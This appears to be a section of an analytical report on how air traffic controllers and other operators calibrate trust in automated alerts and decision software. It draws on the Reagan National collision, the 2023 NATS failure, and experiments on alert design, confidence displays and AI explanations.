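Staff told investigators that alerts like this one were "pretty common" and that they heard them "often". In the last half hour, the alert was audible behind 18 of the controller's transmissions, though one alert can last through several. Radar replays of the last 18 minutes showed five separate alerts, or one about every three and a half minutes. Controllers said that the alert often sounded for aircraft that were already moving apart, or continued after they had dealt with the conflict.

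The software looks for conflicts in three ways, some based on where the aircraft are heading and others on where they are now. But every alert has the same sound and flashing letters, so the controller has to work out from the rest of the display whether a collision is seconds away or not going to happen. The NTSB recommended alerts that reflect the severity of the conflict.

The controller's quick response gives little reason to think he had learned to ignore the alert. He contacted the helicopter about six seconds after the alert began, and spent part of that time finishing an exchange with another helicopter. By comparison, FAA researchers found delays of more than a minute in ordinary responses. The alert may not have prompted his call, since he recalled spotting the conflict during his own scan. The operations supervisor, who was listening to the controller's transmissions on a loudspeaker,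 did not remember the alert.

The controller's wording matters more than his timing. FAA rules called for a safety alert that gave the position of the other aircraft and, if possible, an order to turn, climb or descend immediately. The NTSB concluded that such an alert could have allowed either crew to avoid the collision. The controller instead asked a question, and he never warned the jet. If most alerts are false, a quick check with the pilot is often sensible. With 100 seconds left, it takes up little of the available time, but here the question, the instruction and the reply used more than a quarter of the remaining 20 seconds.

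The controller may have checked before giving an order because he was used to false alerts. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, the NTSB's presentation on the controllers' performance, Wilson (2026) calls desensitization "a concern", but the board did not conclude that it happened in this case. For the general claim that false alerts desensitize controllers, the board relied on the earlier FAA study of alerts, which had not shown the effect either. Only one of the report's 74 new findings deals with the tower's conflict alert, and the statement of probable cause does not mention the alert.

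The board's explanation for the controller's question has more to do with workload and expectation. Asking took less thought than composing a safety alert, and the controller expected the pilot to do what he had said he would do. There is good evidence of overtrust in pilots' reports rather than in software. A former manager said that the tower relied on pilots to keep themselves apart from other traffic "99% of the time". An Army instructor admitted that he had sometimes reported traffic in sight before seeing it, confident that he would find it in the next 15 to 20 seconds. Two months before the accident, FAA auditors had heard the tower telling airliners that helicopters had them in sight before the helicopters had reported it.

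Controllers could hardly have learned otherwise from experience, because when a pilot fails to spot the other aircraft but the two don't collide, the controller counts the episode as another success. Operators do the same with automation whose failures they never notice.

The controller's workload made it harder for him to notice that anything was wrong. About 90 seconds before the collision, he had 12 aircraft on his frequencies, five of them helicopters. He spent 60 percent of the last two minutes speaking or listening on the radio. The tower's procedures normally called for a separate controller to handle helicopters until 9:30 on weekday evenings, and enough people were on duty to do this, but the supervisor had left both jobs with one controller. The supervisor believed that the tower was working only "one helicopter at a time", although radar data showed four or five on frequency for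 much of the last 13 minutes. The supervisor had also worked for more than two hours without a break, and the NTSB thought this had probably made him less alert.

The board considered the FAA's even earlier decisions the most important. The agency had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, had failed to review the route regularly, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. At the route's maximum height of 200 feet, a helicopter over the river's eastern shore would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the correct descent. With so little room, even a well-designed alert would have either sounded late or sounded for nearly every pair of aircraft that passed.

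### A failure that stopped the system

Britain's flight planning system had an obvious failure on August 28, 2023. The software that receives flight plans for NATS, the country's main air traffic control provider, encountered a plan containing two different waypoints with the same name, as Airport Industry-News' *UK Civil Aviation Authority to review of NATS technical failure* reports. The software stopped processing plans. The system shut down to maintain safety, and staff had to continue by hand, according to ADS's *CAA to launch independent review of NATS technical issue* (2023).

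The NATS technical failure disrupted travel for more than 700,000 passengers, and an inquiry for the Civil Aviation Authority made 34 recommendations (The Independent, 2024). But the transport secretary, responding to NATS's preliminary report, said that there had been no safety issues (*UK Civil Aviation Authority to launch independent review of NATS technical failure*, International Airport Review, 2023).

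Operators could tell that they should stop relying on this software even without well-calibrated trust, because it had stopped producing output. If it had chosen a waypoint other than the one the airline meant, it could have given controllers a plausible but incorrect route, and they would have had to notice the error among thousands of correct plans. Stopping caused a delay, but it avoided a possible safety problem by exposing a failure that might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

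A failure can be hard to fix even when the system announces it. Newswav's *Engineer's password problem contributed to air traffic control failure* (2024), drawing on the CAA inquiry's report, says that a junior engineer on site began checks as soon as the system failed, but the next-level support engineer did not hear about it for another 34 minutes. The support engineer was working remotely and then had trouble logging in because the system could not readily verify the password. Everyone involved knew that the software had failed, but it took them much longer to find out why.

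The announcement only partly explains the safe outcome. Flight planning happens before an aircraft reaches the controller, and airlines can hold flights on the ground while staff process the plans by hand. The controller at Reagan National, by contrast, had 26 seconds and two aircraft that could not stop. A manual fallback is safe only if operators can reduce traffic to a level they can handle without the software, and do so before they must make the next dangerous decision.

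### Hindsight and the cases nobody investigates

The controller at Reagan National had five alerts in 18 minutes and did not know which one would matter, as readers of the accident report do. The NTSB concluded that his assistant should have been watching aircraft in the last two minutes instead of writing down what the helicopters were doing. That may be right, but note-taking was a normal part of her job, and nobody would have questioned it if there had been no collision. The board's judgement that the tower should have separated the two control positions depends much less on hindsight. The tower's procedures already set out when to separate them, and the traffic was heavy whether or not a collision followed.

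Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by reconstructing events as each person experienced them. Johnson (2004) did this in *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report*, constructing a more detailed timeline from the perspectives of both crews and the controller. Such a timeline can establish what was on a screen or audible on a frequency at a given moment, but not whether the person noticed it or how much they trusted it.

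Investigations also leave out nearly all the cases that ended well. If the tower's rate of five alerts in 18 minutes held for ten hours a day, its controllers would hear about 60,000 a year. If they responded to 10,000 of those by asking the pilot a question, and one case ended in a collision, an investigator would see only that case. To learn whether questions are more dangerous than orders, someone would also have to study the other 9,999 cases and those in which controllers gave an order at once.

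The same problem affects conditions present at the time of an accident. Reagan National had staffed its helicopter position separately for only about 80 minutes on the day of the collision, so an accident at a random moment would probably have happened with the positions combined, even if combining them did no harm. The fact that they were combined at the time therefore adds almost nothing to the NTSB's case that combining them did harm. That case is reasonable, but it rests on other evidence, namely the number of aircraft, the time the controller spent on the radio, and research on how high workload affects attention.

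Near misses can add to the evidence from accidents if someone reports and investigates them. The Rosslyn near-collisions gave the Metro a chance to find its faulty circuits four years before the fatal collision at Fort Totten. But near misses are also selected cases. The Rosslyn circuit had carried trains for at least 17 years with the same defect, and a controller who judged it by its results would have had good reason to trust it.

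Evidence of what operators believed is usually the weakest part of the record, because it comes from people who know the outcome and may face blame for it. During the Washington investigation, some FAA staff feared retaliation, and a few would talk only because they had retired or were about to. At the public hearing, the NTSB had to separate managers from their subordinates for fear that the managers were influencing the answers. In other cases there is nobody to ask. The only evidence of what the operator of train 112 believed is that she announced her train would be moving shortly and pressed a brake button too late.

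## Tests of ways to improve calibration

After an accident, investigators can recommend changes, as the NTSB did when it asked for conflict alerts that reflect severity, but someone has to test whether those changes help. A change that makes operators trust software more, or respond to it faster, improves calibration only if they still doubt the software when it is wrong. It must also work when traffic is disrupted or the software has failed, and be quick enough for a busy operator to use. Few experiments check all of this, and many of the most promising results come from outside traffic control.

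### Alerts that name the danger

Kearney, Li and Lin (2016) tested alert sounds with 77 Irish controllers in *The Impact of Alerting Design on Air Traffic Controllers' Response*. The controllers' system, COOPANS, gave the same four beeps whether two aircraft were in conflict, one was too low or one was about to enter restricted airspace. The new alert replaced the middle two beeps with a spoken word, "conflict", "altitude" or "airspace", repeated once. About half the controllers heard the original alert and the rest heard the new one. Each controller looked at three still images of a radar display with 18 aircraft and marked the aircraft responsible for the alert.

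| Type of alert | Response to beeps (seconds) | Response to spoken word (seconds) | Approximate share of alerts in operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conflict | 5.2 | 2.6 | 92% |
| Restricted airspace | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6% |
| Low altitude | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2% |

The spoken word saved 2.6 seconds on conflict alerts and less than a second on the others. Kearney and colleagues point out that the display labels altitude and airspace alerts by type but does not label conflict alerts. The word "conflict" therefore gave controllers information they could not read on the screen. A written label might have helped as much, but the researchers did not test one.

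COOPANS gives about 90 seconds' warning of a conflict, so the saving is about 3 percent of the available time. At Reagan National, where the alert began 26 seconds before the collision, the same saving would have been a tenth of the available time. Kearney and colleagues also suggest a productivity gain of 1 percent, worth about €2.7 million a year to the five countries that use the system. Faster responses alone could not produce that gain, because 1 percent of an eight-hour shift is 288 seconds, and each controller would have to receive nearly 120 alerts per shift to save that much time.

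The experiment could not show whether spoken alerts improve calibration, because every alert was true and the controllers knew that one was coming. In a driving study in the handbook by Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin, drivers reacted faster to sounds that suggested the hazard than to conventional warnings, but they also braked more often when no collision was imminent. Controllers might likewise respond faster to a spoken alert because they check it less, and a test with only true alerts could not detect this. The Irish controllers also had no pilots to talk to, and a spoken alert may be harder to take in than a beep during a radio conversation.

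### The alert design handbook

Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin, anaesthesiologists at the University of Chicago, wrote their handbook with FAA funding, but it does not represent the agency's views. They recommend spoken alerts for the most urgent dangers, citing evidence from outside aviation, but say further tests should establish whether they help or distract controllers. They also recommend grading alerts by urgency and showing how likely the danger is. Graded warnings helped drivers keep control of their cars in simulated emergencies, and alarms that showed likelihood helped people divide their attention between two tasks. According to the handbook, no air traffic control system yet uses graded alerts of this kind.

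The Conflict Probe, an existing US tool, uses the likelihood of a conflict to decide when to warn the controller. It shows conflicts that are certain 20 minutes ahead and less likely ones proportionately later, down to a minimum of 10 minutes ahead. A pair of aircraft with a 50 percent chance of conflict would appear 15 minutes ahead. The delay gives doubtful conflicts time to disappear before the tool interrupts the controller. A controller could in theory work out the likelihood from the timing of the warning, but reading it on the display would be easier.

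The handbook also proposes letting controllers tell the software that they have already dealt with a conflict. The software would then silence the alert but keep monitoring the two aircraft, and sound it again if the situation got worse. Besides reducing noise, this might improve trust, because controllers may count alerts about conflicts they have already dealt with as false.

Some facilities switch off conflict alerts in areas with many nuisance alerts. Reviewers then examine 20 percent of the aircraft pairs that would have triggered an alert, and the facility restores the alerts if any of those pairs needed one. A review like this might have exposed the altitude warning that Guam had switched off for four years. The review is better at finding common problems than rare ones. If reviewers choose pairs at random, they have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one needed alert when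 ten were suppressed, but only a 20 percent chance when one was.

The handbook's main product is a structured interview in which controllers and designers work through 15 properties of an alert, such as its priority, its location and whether a controller can suppress it. Two studies tested the interview. In one, controllers used it to assess the existing conflict alert. In the other, display specialists from the controllers' union used it to design an alarm for microbursts (sudden, dangerous downdraughts), and their choices matched those of a large sample of controllers. These studies support the interview as a way to find out what controllers want. To show that the resulting alerts improve calibration, researchers would have to compare how controllers respond to true and false alerts from the old and new designs.

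### Showing how confident the system is

An overall reliability figure does not help an operator decide whether to accept a particular recommendation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration*, tested a display that showed a system's continually updated confidence in its own ability. The system was a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle an abnormal situation, ice on their aircraft. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) reports that the display improved both calibration and the joint performance of the pilots and the system.

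An automated aid can also convey confidence through its tone of voice. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023), students identified the class and heading of 96 ships through a simulated periscope. An automated aid called SAM gave advice that was right half the time. For one group, SAM's voice fell at the end of correct advice, as in a statement, and rose on the part that was wrong, as in a question. A second group heard rises and falls at random, and a third heard a monotone. Whether SAM appeared as a humanoid robot or a camera lens made no detectable difference to trust or calibration.

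Carter and colleagues measured calibration by how well students separated good advice from bad. The group with the informative voice scored 4.54, and the group with the monotone voice scored 2.06. For a student who is as likely to accept bad advice as to reject good advice, a score of 2.06 means accepting about 85 percent of the good advice and 15 percent of the bad, and a score of 4.54 means accepting about 99 percent of the good and 1 percent of the bad.

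SAM's voice rose every time the advice was wrong and never when it was right, an accuracy no real system could match. If software could detect all its own errors, designers would have it withhold the bad advice. The result therefore shows how much people can gain from perfect information about confidence, and a real display would help less.

The poor performance of the other two groups is more surprising, because they could have predicted SAM's errors without the voice. Judging by the published reliability figures, SAM was always right in clear conditions and at close range in haze, and always wrong in fog and at long range in haze. The researchers had told all the students that SAM performed poorly in haze and fog, especially at long range, and showed them the correct answer after every ship. Yet there was little evidence that either group got better at judging the advice during the experiment.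 The students may have found it hard to tell haze from fog or near from far. Even so, a general warning about the conditions in which software fails seems much less useful than a signal attached to each piece of advice.

The students' average trust rating was 5.39 with the informative voice, 4.90 with the random one and 4.55 with the monotone. There was negligible evidence of a difference in ratings between the informative and random voices, although the two groups used the advice very differently. By contrast, *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment in which information about a system improved people's judgement of its reliability but barely changed their willingness to take its advice. A remedy may therefore change ratings much more than decisions, or the reverse.

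In traffic control, a confidence display would be most useful for uncertainty that the software can calculate, such as the effect of wind on an aircraft's future position. It would not help when the software lacks information that would lower the confidence it displays. Route-setting software with an out-of-date timetable could show high confidence in a poor decision, and operators who had learned to trust the display would have more reason to accept that decision.

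### Telling users how often alerts are false

Telling people the false alert rate is cheaper than building a new display. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested this approach in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* with 70 people from a university, who searched sonar images for naval mines. An automated aid drew a box around anything it identified as a mine. The aid was right for 83 percent of images throughout, but the researchers changed the balance between its false alerts and its misses, and told half the participants about the change.

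| | Low setting | High setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False alerts in 50 images without a mine | 6 | 12 |
| Misses in 50 images with a mine | 11 | 5 |
| Share of alerts that were true | 87% | 79% |
| Share of images without an alert that had no mine | 80% | 88% |

Participants who knew about the change trusted the aid more, but their trust did not differ between the two settings. This could be good calibration, because the aid made 17 errors in 100 images at either setting. However, at the high setting a calibrated user would comply with the aid slightly less and rely on its silence slightly more, and a single trust score cannot show both changes.

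The instructions also overstated how often the aid would give false alerts. Participants were told to expect one on 12 or 24 percent of trials, depending on the setting. Those percentages applied only to images without a mine, which made up half the trials, so the true figures were 6 and 12 percent. The informed group trusted the aid more after hearing that it gave twice as many false alerts as it did. They may have been reassured that somebody had explained the aid and chosen its setting deliberately, regardless of the numbers.

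The information had some effect on decisions, as uninformed participants reported mines more readily at the high setting while informed participants changed little. But knowing the aid's error rate did not show participants how to combine its judgement with their own, and the informed group was no better at telling mines from other objects. Participants averaged 84 percent accuracy in their second block without the aid, and 81 and 82 percent with it. If their errors were independent of the aid's, someone who combined the two sources of evidence optimally could have reached about 92 percent.

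A controller could easily misunderstand a similar briefing. In the earlier example of 10,000 encounters, the software gave a false alert in 1 percent of the encounters without a conflict, but 91 percent of its alerts were false. Either figure could be called the false alert rate. A controller who heard "1 percent" would expect nearly every alert to be true. A briefing should therefore state the share of alerts that are true, and ideally how that share changes in a storm.

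### Prompting people who seem to overtrust

Okamura and Yamada tested a prompt that appears only when a person's behaviour suggests overtrust. In their online experiment, 116 people flew a simulated drone over a road. At each checkpoint, they either looked for potholes themselves or left the inspection to the drone. The automatic inspection was 90 percent accurate in good weather and 50 percent in bad weather. The researchers designed the images so that people inspecting them would average more than 75 percent. An indicator always showed how reliable the automatic inspection was.

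The software detected overtrust when a participant chose automatic inspection in bad weather at least twice in three checkpoints. It then gave one of four cues, depending on the participant's group: a warning sign, a falling tone, a written message or a cartoon drone. Participants without a cue kept choosing automatic inspection despite the indicator. Cues made people change their choices, and one of the four cue groups performed significantly better than the group without cues.

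This seems to conflict with McGuirl and Sarter's finding that a continuous display of confidence helped. Attention could explain the difference. Pilots flying into ice have a strong reason to look at information about it, but the drone's indicator was in a corner of the screen while participants steered. A confidence display works only if operators notice when it changes, and they have many other things to look at during a disruption.

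The method also requires information about when a person would do better than the automation. In the drone experiment, the researchers supplied this information. A road authority could supply some of it in a snowstorm, because weather stations can report the snow that makes the sensors unreliable. In a silent failure, neither the automation nor the monitoring software detects that reliability has fallen, so no prompt appears.

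Prompts can also be false alerts. Suppose operators overtrust the software in 1 percent of decisions, and the monitor prompts them in 90 percent of those cases and 5 percent of the others. Only about 15 percent of its prompts would be justified. Operators would then have to calibrate their trust in the prompts as well as in the software.

### Explanations from AI controllers

MAHALO found that fuller explanations had no significant overall effect on whether controllers accepted advice. Several projects in 2025 and 2026 looked at what controllers can learn from explanations. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes sessions in which controllers thought aloud while watching two AI agents, Hawk and Falcon, run a simulated sector. The display showed which aircraft each agent had treated as relevant to a decision.

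The controllers noticed that Hawk was allowing for one aircraft catching up with another at only 12 knots, which one of them called "basically nothing". At that speed, the faster aircraft would need 25 minutes to gain five miles. The controllers concluded that Hawk was too cautious about aircraft catching up with one another. This conclusion is more useful than a reliability figure because it shows when to expect poor decisions.

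This was a favourable case, though, because the display marked an aircraft that did not matter, so the controllers could spot the unnecessary caution. If an agent ignored an aircraft that did matter, the controller would have to notice that a mark was missing. Students in the simulated control experiments often did not notice when software failed to highlight a conflict. The controllers were also only observing, so the sessions could not test whether the display would have led them to overrule a bad decision in time.

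Explanations can also come after the event. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes Mallard, an agent whose timeline lets controllers replay a conflict step by step and see how the software classified it, which strategy it chose and how the aircraft's planned routes changed. The designers intend this partly for reviews after training scenarios, when it would take no time away from managing live traffic. The replays could give controllers some of the feedback they rarely get at work. Researchers could test this by comparing the later decisions of controllers who had used the replays with those of controllers who had not.

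In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti and Gigante (2026) plan to add counterfactual explanations, which show what would have led the software to decide differently. They leave tests in more realistic traffic to future work.

How much explanation an operator can use depends on the time available. A traffic manager considering a SMART recommendation hours ahead can read a page of reasons, but a controller with 26 seconds can take in only a few words. Controllers therefore have to do most of their learning beforehand, and much of it may come from colleagues. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), an observational study of British controllers, concludes that sharing knowledge informally matters as much as formal training. Replays might therefore be most useful when controllers discuss them together, with an instructor who can correct mistaken beliefs before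 they spread.

### Staged failures and manual practice

Reliable software rarely fails, so trainers can stage failures in a simulator to give operators experience with them. Most of the evidence on whether this improves calibration is indirect, and it is not especially encouraging. In the simulated air traffic study reported by General Aviation News, people with more automation were still slower to detect a second failure, even after experiencing the first.

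If trust follows the delta rule, the effect of a staged failure on general trust would soon fade. With a learning rate of 0.05, one failure lowers trust from 0.99 to 0.94. After 60 correct decisions, less than a third of a percentage point of that drop remains. A signaller at a busy junction would see 60 decisions in just over two hours. More frequent staged failures would keep trust lower, but if the real software fails once in 10,000 decisions, operators would learn to expect far too many failures.

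The effects of training should last longer if it teaches operators when failures are likely. For example, a trainer could cancel a train without updating the timetable and let the signaller discover that the software is still holding a junction for it. The signaller would learn a cause of failure and its warning sign, which remain useful even after the software makes many correct decisions. Evidence for this approach is mixed. Of the two earlier experiments in which researchers taught users when a tool was weak, only one found better decisions, and only under high workload.

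Operators also need the skill to take over. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024), in *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*, measured how well people could judge by eye whether two aircraft would conflict, then had them supervise automation that sometimes failed. Those who judged conflicts better intervened faster and more accurately, although much of the variation between people remained unexplained. This is better evidence for selecting skilled operators than for training them, because people who judge conflicts well may also be more attentive or quicker in general, and practice might improve judgement without improving those qualities.

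Manual practice also has drawbacks. In live traffic it increases workload, and operators learn nothing about how the software would have handled the same decisions. The signaller who worked by hand at weekends practised in light traffic, which is safe but poor preparation for a disruption. A simulator can provide heavy traffic and compare the operator's decisions with the software's, but simulator sessions take staff away from the control room.

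### Automation that adapts to the operator

Adaptive automation adjusts the software's share of the work to suit the operator's condition. It can take over tasks when the operator is overloaded, or hand them back when the operator has too little to do and is losing track of the traffic. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* (2019) applied this approach with 14 professional controllers, using their brain signals to control the changes. Brain signals may show that a controller's attention is drifting, but an alert controller can still overtrust the software.

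Handing an overloaded operator's decisions to the software could make those decisions worse during a disruption. Workload rises when traffic is disrupted, which is also when the software's decisions are likely to be poorest. In the earlier example, the software was right 70 percent of the time in abnormal cases and the operator 85 percent. Handing over decisions would improve them only if overload had reduced the operator's accuracy below 70 percent. It would be safer for the software to take over routine work in unaffected areas, as signallers already arrange for themselves, and leave the disrupted area to the operator.

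Handing tasks back to operators during a busy period carries a different risk, because it could make the automation's failures harder to catch. When their workload rose, the Australian students were less likely to catch a conflict the automation had missed. To use adaptive automation safely, designers need to know how operators respond when it malfunctions in heavy traffic.

*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (2026) describes a simulation that includes this combination. Participants handled more than 15 aircraft and up to three conflicts at a time. They worked for eight minutes with high automation, eight with low automation and eight with high automation that malfunctioned. Because the malfunctions always came last, their effects would be hard to separate from those of fatigue or practice.

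Eye movements might show more precisely what help an operator needs. *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection* (2025) reports that in simulated conflicts between two aircraft, people erred mostly because they didn't notice the conflict. With three aircraft, they noticed the conflict but failed to plan a solution. The study suggests an alert for the first problem and recommended solutions for the second, and calls for further work with professional controllers.

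An alert that sounded only for conflicts the controller had not noticed could eliminate many nuisance alerts, because controllers often act before an alert sounds. But silence could then mean either that there was no conflict or that the software had inferred from the controller's gaze that they had already seen it. A controller who had looked at two aircraft without recognising the danger would get no warning and could not tell why the alert was silent.
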